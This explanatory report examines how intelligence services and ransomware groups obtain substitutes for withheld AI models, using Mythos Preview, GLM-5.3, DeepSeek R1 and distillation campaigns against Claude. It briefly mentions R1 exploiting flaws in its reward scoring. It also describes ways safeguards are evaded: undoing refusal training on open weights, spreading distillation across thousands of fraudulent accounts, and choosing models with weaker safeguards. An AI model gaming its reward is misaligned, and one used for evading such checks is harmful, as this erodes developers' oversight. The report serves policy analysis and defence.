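# How quickly state agencies and criminal groups replace withheld AI models

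## What counts as a substitute for a withheld model

A withheld model is an AI model that its developer or a government keeps from general use. Some withheld models stay inside the company. Others go only to chosen users, or go on general sale with some functions removed. Developers usually withhold a model because it can do something dangerous and they want defenders to prepare before attackers have the same ability. Whether this works depends on how soon a foreign intelligence service or a ransomware group (criminals who lock an organisation's files and demand payment) will be able to do the same things anyway.

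The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build working attacks on software without human help, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. Instead of selling it, Anthropic gave it to a group of large companies under the name Project Glasswing and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*, to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The American government later tried to restrict newer versions through an export control directive, since lifted, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) credits the Glasswing defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. It also states that similarly capable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu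 AI (Z.ai outside China). But "similarly capable" can mean several things, and intelligence services and ransomware groups get such models in different ways and at different times.

### Weights, access and safeguards

In practice, a trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file private and offers the model only as a service, which customers' software reaches through an interface called an API. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download.

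Most safeguards depend on the developer controlling access to the model. The developer can then filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. It can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training is part of the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers who publish the weights permanently lose the filters, the monitoring and the power to withdraw the model, and that people who hold the weights can often undo refusal training easily. The nonprofit Far.ai also found hundreds of ways past the refusals of two closed models, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Their developers can at least repair those models afterwards, while nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people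 have already downloaded.

### Use, a copy, or another model that does the job

Someone who wants a particular ability of a withheld model may only need *use* of the model, by sending requests through an account that the developer has approved. Use lasts as long as the account does, and the developer can see the requests. They could instead obtain a *copy* of the weights, which the developer cannot watch or switch off, but they would need machines to run it and would get none of the later improvements. They could also obtain *another model with that ability*, even one that is worse than the withheld model at everything else.

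A substitute is anything that lets an actor do a stated task about as well as the withheld model would. It can be an older model with better software around it. Drew Dennison, technical chief of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that results in his firm's tests varied most with the "harness", the software that scopes the code and points the model at the parts open to attack, and less with the model itself. A review that compares only models can therefore miss a substitute that attackers already have.

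### The task and the threshold

Breaking into a computer through a software flaw requires at least finding the flaw and building an exploit, a working attack that uses it. Mythos Preview's lead over other models was much clearer in exploit building. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building, and put the model about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It had no comparable measure for finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations rose steeply after the launch, but so did spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

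Now take GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. Semgrep tested it on detecting one common class of access-control flaw, where it scored 39% on a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms. The best Claude model in the test scored 37%. On building exploits, Dennison's verdict was that "Nothing open-weight is close". GLM-5.2 was thus a plausible substitute for finding flaws of that class and no substitute at all for turning them into attacks. (Only plausible, because Semgrep compared it with Claude models on general sale and not with Mythos Preview. The inference leans on Epoch AI's finding that models before Mythos Preview were already good at discovery.)

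Whether a model counts as a substitute can depend entirely on how the task is worded. The security company AISLE took a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and gave the relevant piece of code to eight other models. All eight spotted the flaw, including a very small one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text by which developers are billed), according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The test shows that these models can recognise the flaw in code that somebody has already picked out. Finding it in an entire operating system is harder, and the test didn't establish whether the small models could do that.

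Judging whether a substitute performs "about as well" as the withheld model also requires a threshold. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offers one way to set it. Its assessment of Kimi K3, another open-weight model, divided exploit building into milestones and counted the tasks on which a model reached each one. A reviewer can choose the relevant milestone and check which models reach it. Choosing a lower milestone gives an earlier date of substitution. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in CAISI's assessment, but it scored zero on a separate Anthropic test that counted only complete takeovers of a program's control flow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 4% on that test and Mythos Preview scored 6%.

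The difference between 4% and 6% is too small to rank the models, because GLM-5.3's figure comes from only 100 tasks. ExploitBench, a larger test, uses flaws in the engine that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. It seems fair to call GLM-5.3 a substitute for that task when the threshold is a complete exploit. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

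Even then, the task tests whether a model can build an exploit, not whether a crime succeeds. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, accepts that GLM-5.3 crosses the threshold Mythos Preview had set, but stresses that an exploit is one step among several. He gives the example of a Firefox flaw that Epoch AI's staff exploited with GLM-5.3, where an attacker would still need victims to visit a prepared website. More than a month after the weights were released, he had seen little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of disclosures of severe vulnerabilities in October 2026 then made him nervous about that judgement, though he largely stood by it.

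### Four routes to a substitute

**Theft** of the weights yields a copy. The thief has to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider, but needs no further contact afterward. This mostly takes skill at intrusion, and running the stolen model takes far less computing power than training one. How difficult the theft is depends on how well the developer guards the file. A report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND therefore defines five security levels for developers, based on the attackers they might face. These range from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, one co-author's security firm. A later RAND report extends the scheme to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which are harder to protect than weights because they are not all in one place. A thief who takes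 only know-how still has to train a model, so this kind of theft speeds up independent development rather than replacing it.

**Distillation** means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain some of the teacher's abilities without access to the teacher's weights. Distillation takes machine-learning engineers, a decent starting model, computing power, and many answers from the teacher. Those answers are hard to get from a withheld model because few accounts can query it, so the distiller may have to use a weaker related model that is generally available. Researchers at the company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The claim remains unproven, and neither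 alleged teacher was Mythos Preview.

**Intermediated access** is use of the restricted model through a reseller, a partner, a contractor or somebody else's account. It requires the least skill and almost no computing power, only money or the right contact. But every request passes through the developer's systems, where any remaining safeguards still apply, and access stops when the developer notices the arrangement. Each additional approved organisation is another possible intermediary, which is a drawback of sharing a model with dozens of defenders.

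**Independent development** means building an equivalent without any contact with the withheld model. This route has the highest upfront cost. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of that time at tens of millions of dollars, and noted that running one is vastly cheaper.

The price of reaching a given ability then falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how the largest investors in computing power usually reach a dangerous ability first, and efficiency gains soon let more and more actors recreate it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two policy aims: keeping rivals away from the moving frontier, and keeping everyone away from a fixed level of ability. The second is much harder, because often only a couple of years separate a world-class computing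 cluster from a gaming chip that can do the same thing. A withheld model's abilities on the day it is announced are a fixed level in this sense.

### Who can take which route

Some actors can train or steal a substitute model, while others must wait for one they can download or buy access to one. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) already drew this distinction. It argued that limits on the spread of AI code would not fully succeed, partly because motivated and well-resourced actors can turn to espionage, but that a combination of measures could probably reduce the risk from less capable actors.

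The intelligence services of the major powers can train a substitute or steal one, while ransomware groups usually have to buy one or wait for one they can download. This difference depends on capability rather than legal status. A small state with neither an AI industry nor a strong intrusion service is in the same position as a ransomware group, and a capable gang might steal a model from a careless developer. Because state services can also download and buy models, a major power should rarely have to wait longer than a criminal group for a model that can do the same task, and may wait much less.

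When a company with the money and engineers to train a model releases its weights, everyone who can run the model gets a substitute on the same day. Running it can be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. But GLM-5.3 needs an enormous amount of computing power to run at a workable level, as Tom's Hardware notes, so a group without such machines has to rent them or pay a hosting company, which may be able to see what the group is doing. The wait ends when the weights can be downloaded, which may be later than the announcement. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would hold the weights back for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*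 (2026).

### Substitution time, substitution rate and capability lag

Substitution time is the time from a stated starting date until a given actor has a substitute for a given task. A figure for it is meaningful only if it specifies the actor, the task and the starting date. The starting date is normally the model's announcement, which is public and easy to check, but other writers use different starting points. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) counts from when laboratories disclose a dangerous ability to governments until it spreads to malicious or irresponsible actors. Toner's "adaptation buffer" begins once people know what attackers will soon be able to do, which can be before anyone has built the model. Both concern the preparation window, the time in which defenders have a capability and attackers do not yet have a substitute.

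The substitution rate, which statisticians would call a hazard, is the chance that an actor who still has no substitute will obtain one in a given month. This rate can change over time. For a ransomware group, it may be close to zero for months and then jump when someone publishes a suitable open-weight model. Different groups' chances are also not independent, because a single release can give all of them a substitute.

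Outsiders usually can't tell when an intelligence service or a gang obtained its substitute. Analysts do know when models are released, so they measure capability lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight or foreign model that scores as well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3 on cyber benchmarks. Lag is a useful proxy for actors who must wait for a model they can download. It may greatly overstate the delay for an agency that has stolen the weights or a buyer with a borrowed account, and it understates the delay for a gang that cannot yet run the new model.

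The measured lag also depends on what the test covers. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in overall ability to a model from December 2025 and in cyber ability to one from February 2026, a lag of about six months on the first measure and about four on the second. UK AISI found a lag of four months on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, and warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview. Where an older model in a good harness could already do the task, the substitution time was zero when the withheld model was announced, regardless of the lag.

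## DeepSeek R1, four months after OpenAI's o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model not trained to reason this way, scored 12%. OpenAI put a weaker early version, o1-preview, into ChatGPT the same day. It kept the weights private. It also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

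On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores. This is the best documented case of independent development, because DeepSeek described R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and added detail in the supplement to a peer-reviewed version. Nature published that version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. American officials dispute that DeepSeek developed R1 independently.

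o1 wasn't a withheld model in the full sense, since ChatGPT users could try the preview. OpenAI withheld the weights, the reasoning and most of the method. So the case shows how soon a well-equipped rival matched an ability that it had seen demonstrated but not explained.

The figure of 130 days also depends on the threshold. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%. The two were also nearly level in competitive programming, but R1 scored only 30% on a test of factual recall, compared with o1's 47%. (DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1's API was hard to reach from mainland China.) On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75% and o1 80%. R1 therefore seems to be a substitute for o1 in competition mathematics and programming, but not for looking things up. If the threshold is o1-preview, Alibaba was faster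 than DeepSeek. Its QwQ-32B-Preview, released before the end of 2024, scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with o1-preview's 45%, but it was almost 20 points behind on a test of graduate-level science.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own large model, which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books to continue text. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model's attempts at a task are scored and training makes the better ones more likely.

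The first result was R1-Zero, which got no worked solutions at this stage, only problems whose answers software can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. Simple rules scored them: a mathematical answer had to match the known answer, a program had to pass its tests, and the reasoning had to stand between the right markers. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the other 15:

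advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the weights towards whatever the right attempts had in common. If all 16 attempts are right or all 16 are wrong, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The base model therefore has to be good enough to succeed occasionally.

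R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 such steps. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work without being shown how. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek made R1 in four stages to fix this. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions, most of them correct R1-Zero solutions that people and language models had rewritten. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language. Next, it had the resulting model solve a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek used the rewards for general helpfulness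 only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model started to exploit flaws in the scoring when it trained on them for longer.

The main training runs took less than two weeks of the 130 days. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same machines. DeepSeek puts the total at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Most of the 130 days must have gone into other work, such as preparing data and trying methods that failed.

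### What a rival learns from an announcement

OpenAI disclosed in a few sentences of its post that o1 had learned to use its chain of thought through reinforcement learning, and that its scores kept rising both with more of this training and with more thinking time per question. It did not describe the training problems, the scoring or the size of the model.

Even this little information can remove much of a rival's doubt about whether an approach works. DeepSeek's early experiments used two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Substantial gains came only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. A team that didn't know whether the approach could work might reasonably have stopped after the small models failed. Once OpenAI had published a rising curve, it made more sense to pay for a larger attempt, though whether DeepSeek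 reasoned this way is unknown. The announcement didn't spare DeepSeek every dead end. The company also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately, and a tree search like the one behind the Go program AlphaGo, and gave up on both.

DeepSeek's work was already well under way when OpenAI announced o1. It had published its reinforcement learning algorithm earlier in 2024, and its base model's training data ran to July of that year. The 130 days therefore cover only the time between o1's announcement and R1's release, and a laboratory starting from nothing would have needed longer.

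Later followers had a much easier task because DeepSeek published its method along with the weights. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that by September 2025 other researchers were applying the same methods to existing models and trying to extend them beyond mathematics and code.

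### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

Within days of the release, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it didn't publish that evidence.

DeepSeek responds in the Nature supplement that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It says some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. DeepSeek denies adding such text on purpose in the last phase of that training. If the July 2024 cut-off is right, none of this text can have come from o1, which wasn't yet public.

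This account has two weaknesses. The denial covers the base model's training, but a company that distils another model would normally use the outputs for fine-tuning. The Nature supplement mostly describes fine-tuning data from DeepSeek's own models, but outsiders can't verify this, because testing a finished model doesn't reveal where each training example came from.

DeepSeek also applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1, so its training data can't have included any of o1's reasoning. The trained version scored 22% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. This is good evidence that the method works without a reasoning model as teacher, though the gain is far smaller than R1's.

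The NSA, CISA and the FBI made the most detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory they published in September 2026. It accuses DeepSeek and five more Chinese companies, and a later section covers those five. The agencies say DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1, and that the campaign particularly targeted reasoning abilities.

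The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them came out after R1. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August, and the list also has three later Claude models and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the end of September, even falls outside the advisory's own period. These models can only have contributed to the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time for the original R1. (The remaining two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match any OpenAI product exactly.)

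The list does not include o1. GPT-4o scored 9% on the AIME in DeepSeek's comparison, so imitating it can't explain R1's 80%. The abilities that NSA, CISA and FBI list for DeepSeek are mostly skills such as answering legal questions, creative writing and agentic functions, and they don't include competition mathematics. DeepSeek may still have used o1-preview's visible answers and summaries without the agencies listing it. On the published evidence, though, DeepSeek most likely developed the reasoning step itself, on top of a model that had learned something from OpenAI's outputs, by accident or on purpose. In that case, 130 days is a fair figure for the reasoning step, but an actor with no American outputs to learn from might have needed longer for the whole model.

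The agencies also call DeepSeek's "publicly quoted training costs of $5.6M" misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. If DeepSeek did buy such data, they are right that its price belongs in the total, but they don't estimate it. As their own footnote shows, the $5.6 million comes from the technical report on V3, so it is not the cost of R1, which took a further $294,000. The R1 figure covers only the main runs and the creation of fine-tuning data, not the preparatory experiments, so neither figure is what a newcomer would have to pay.

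### The catch-up calculation

R1 is one case, and one would like a rule for how long a follower with less computing power needs. If better algorithms and data cut the computing power needed for a given ability by the same factor every year, the follower waits until the requirement has fallen to what it can afford:

years needed = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

The compute ratio is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a gain of 10 times a year would need one year to match the leader's model. Estimates of the gain vary greatly.

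Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress was 3× a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, estimates about 6× by its main method. A direct comparison in its appendix gives a median of 10×, with individual values from 2× to 400×, but the paper treats that method as unreliable. The highest overall estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16× or 60×, depending on how it averaged across levels of ability.

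| Gain per year | Source | Months needed with 1/3 of the compute | With 1/10 | With 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 3 | 7 | 13 |

These estimates partly measure different things. The lowest covers only pre-training, the initial training on text, so it leaves out the kind of progress that produced o1 and R1. MIRI's estimate covers everything that helps a follower reach a level another developer has already reached, including distillation from the leader's model. The main analysis in the 2025 paper is meant to exclude distilled models.

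The data are also poor. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so each trend line is based on a handful of models. MIRI's results for single levels of ability range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold gain per year. A critic in the comments on MIRI's full post objected that the first model to reach a level sometimes uses compute wastefully, which makes later gains look larger. Removing the two models the critic objected to lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic conceded that point, but maintained that later models also do better because developers tune them to the benchmarks. The post's author and the critic then made forecasts for the following year that implied gains of 20-fold and about 13-fold. At those rates, a follower with a tenth of the compute would catch up in 9 and 11 months respectively. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of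 AI progress*, which reviews all these estimates, settles on a guess of a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

MIRI also checked its estimate against two Alibaba models. The second beat the first seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute, which is roughly what would be expected from a gain of 60. But a company improving on its own model already has the data, code and staff, so this is close to the best case for a follower.

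The calculation can't be tested on R1 because OpenAI never disclosed o1's training compute, but it does indicate how much less compute DeepSeek could have used. If efficiency improves threefold a year, 130 days of progress would let a developer match the leader with about two thirds of its compute, or with about a quarter if efficiency improves sixtyfold a year. If DeepSeek had much less than a quarter, efficiency gains after the announcement can't fully explain its speed, and the head start, the published hints or distillation must also have contributed.

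The highest gains probably overstate what a follower could achieve for a model that is really withheld, because they come from a period when followers could query nearly every leading model. I would be wary of using 60 for such a case and would start nearer to 6 or 10.

### How chips change the result

Access to chips enters the formula through the compute ratio. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits twice as long as one with a tenth, whatever the yearly gain. The wait is shorter if the follower's compute grows. At a sixfold yearly gain, a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute waits 15 months if its compute stays constant and 11 months if it doubles every year.

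The formula probably overstates what followers with few chips can achieve, because it assumes that an improvement helps small and large training runs equally. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some advances help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 10- to 50-fold gain in large runs, while some other scale-dependent improvements did little or caused harm in small runs. DeepSeek's failures with its two small models fit this pattern.

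DeepSeek's example shows that a laboratory can improve its models without many more chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made for China to comply with American export rules. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, is 3.8 × 10^24, about 15% more. According to MIRI's full post, that model was among the most capable for its training compute. Such estimates mostly leave out reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek's total compute may have grown faster. Most of the American models on the agencies' list also came out during these months, so distillation may explain part of the improvement. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't reliably hold back a laboratory that can still query the leader's models, but it should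 matter more when the leader's model is withheld.

A state may get to use its own companies' models before the public does. A successful ransomware group could have afforded the last step of making R1, since the weights of V3-Base had been public since December 2024 and DeepSeek put the cost of turning it into R1 at $294,000. The group would have lacked the engineers, but it no longer needed them once DeepSeek released R1 for download on 20 January 2025.

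## The campaigns to distil Claude and other American models

OpenAI never published its evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but in 2026 American developers began to describe such campaigns in more detail. On 12 February OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives committee that deals with competition from China. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. It said that Chinese companies, besides collecting models' written-out reasoning, now generated artificial training data, cleaned it on a large scale and refined their models with a kind of reinforcement learning.

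Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first counts, reporting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic blamed the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access, which a later section covers.

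In June Anthropic told two senators about a larger campaign. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the Qwen models, for 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five.

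| Company | Disclosed | Period (2026) | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | not stated | 150,000 | – |
| Moonshot | February | not stated | 3.4 million | – |
| MiniMax | February | not stated | 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
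| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap by five weeks, so they can't be added together. At the daily rate implied by the June figure, those five weeks would account for about 23 million of the 151 million exchanges. That leaves 128 million for the remaining eight weeks, or about 2.3 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its pace around the time Anthropic complained to the senators, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed in June.

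### What the pace implies

The campaign described in the June letter lasted 45 days. Its 25,000 accounts sent about 640,000 requests a day, an average of about 26 each. A programmer who uses Claude through a coding tool can easily send more than that, so a limit on each account's usage would not have stopped the campaign.

The average assumes that every account was active the whole time, which is unlikely because Anthropic bans such accounts and new ones replace them. If each account lasted a week, about 3,900 would have been active at once, each sending around 165 requests a day, which still looks like a busy developer's usage. The rate varied widely in other campaigns. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 850 each, which should be easier to notice. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days from 5,380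 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day.

A developer therefore has to find what connects the accounts. Anthropic found shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and variations of the same prompt sent tens of thousands of times. It then used network addresses and request metadata to trace the groups of accounts to companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to specific researchers.

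Such patterns become visible only after many requests, and by then the distiller may have enough data. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. Alibaba's operators collected 36 times as many exchanges in 45 days, or about 800,000 every 30 hours. A monitoring team that needed a week to recognise the campaign would have been too late to stop them from collecting a useful dataset.

The number of exchanges overstates the number of training examples, though. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai, and most of them cleaned up material that Z.ai had already collected. A single long programming task can also take dozens of exchanges.

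Even the largest of these datasets is far smaller than what a model needs for its initial training. Anthropic gave no token count for the June campaign, but if the answers averaged a thousand tokens, they came to about 29 billion. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, roughly 500 times as many. Distillation on this scale can therefore only refine a model that is already good.

### From the first request to a trained student

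A distiller first chooses which ability to copy. Each of the three companies in the February disclosure targeted coding and using software tools, or the reasoning that such work requires. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports similar targets for Alibaba.

The distiller then collects answers to problems that it writes itself or takes from its customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. One of these customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance data with what looked like Kimi. This likely state user apparently didn't know that it was using Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China.

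The distiller next throws out wrong or useless answers and puts the rest into a uniform format. It can use the teacher model for this too, as DeepSeek did when it had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. The distiller then trains the student model on the cleaned examples, often followed by reinforcement learning. Finally, it tests the student and can collect more examples where the results are weak.

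Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This figure measures only how soon MiniMax began collecting answers from the new model. To produce a substitute, MiniMax still had to clean the answers, train its own model on them and test the result. Collection alone can take far longer than a day. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the three campaigns ran for weeks to months.

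Z.ai's case allows a rough estimate of how long distillation takes, from the first request to the finished model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai ran a campaign to distil cyber abilities before it released GLM-5.3, and first tried Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on general sale. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If answers from this campaign went into GLM-5.3, which Anthropic doesn't explicitly claim, the process took about ten weeks at most. Z.ai started with a strong model and experienced engineers, so a criminal group would probably take longer.

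Z.ai stopped using Fable 5 because the model's cyber safeguards degraded the answers. Z.ai's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and, for most of the answers, to another American developer's leading model, because they judged that developer's safeguards to be weaker. One developer's precautions can therefore fail to protect an ability that a competitor's model also has.

All these campaigns targeted models on general sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, which only selected users can access. It could have missed some, but a few hundred approved organisations should be much easier to watch than the general public. Anthropic evidently thinks distillers can still gain some of Mythos Preview's abilities from the related models on general sale, since it told the senators that distillation helps China reach those abilities sooner. The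 next section examines the experimental evidence for this.

### The advisory by NSA, CISA and the FBI

The September 2026 advisory adds allegations about OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, which Anthropic could not have observed itself. The NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They say Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. This supports Graphistry's suspicion that GLM-5.2 learned from GPT-5.5, but not its suspicion that the model also learned from Claude Opus 4.8.

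The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the alleged practice as one that Beijing tacitly encouraged but did not direct. The accusation is against companies, and an intelligence service would benefit by using the models those companies produce. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), by the American think tank SCSP, gives some evidence of such use. It finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect state ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

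The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale only shows how much the companies collected, and most of a model's ability can come from its own developer's work even if its training data included millions of answers from foreign models. The lists of models the companies supposedly distilled don't establish the claim either. Moonshot's list has 18 entries, including gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, and one Google image model listed under two names.

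The agencies recommend three countermeasures:

- Developers should look for suspicious prompts and accounts, such as new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed.
- They should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- They should share what they find with other developers, cloud providers and the services that bundle access to several models.

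The second defence, giving suspected distillers worse answers, has limits. The agencies themselves say that the companies doing the distilling already check the quality of answers to detect such defences, and a false alarm would give an honest customer a worse answer. One of Anthropic's measures applies more widely. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, which makes the transcripts less useful to a distiller.

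These measures do little against a distiller who buys other people's conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations that third parties held through legitimate accounts. Anthropic names SenseTime, another Chinese company, as a buyer. The buyer sends no requests of its own, so there is no account to ban, and the counts above may miss these conversations.

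### How well the allegations hold up

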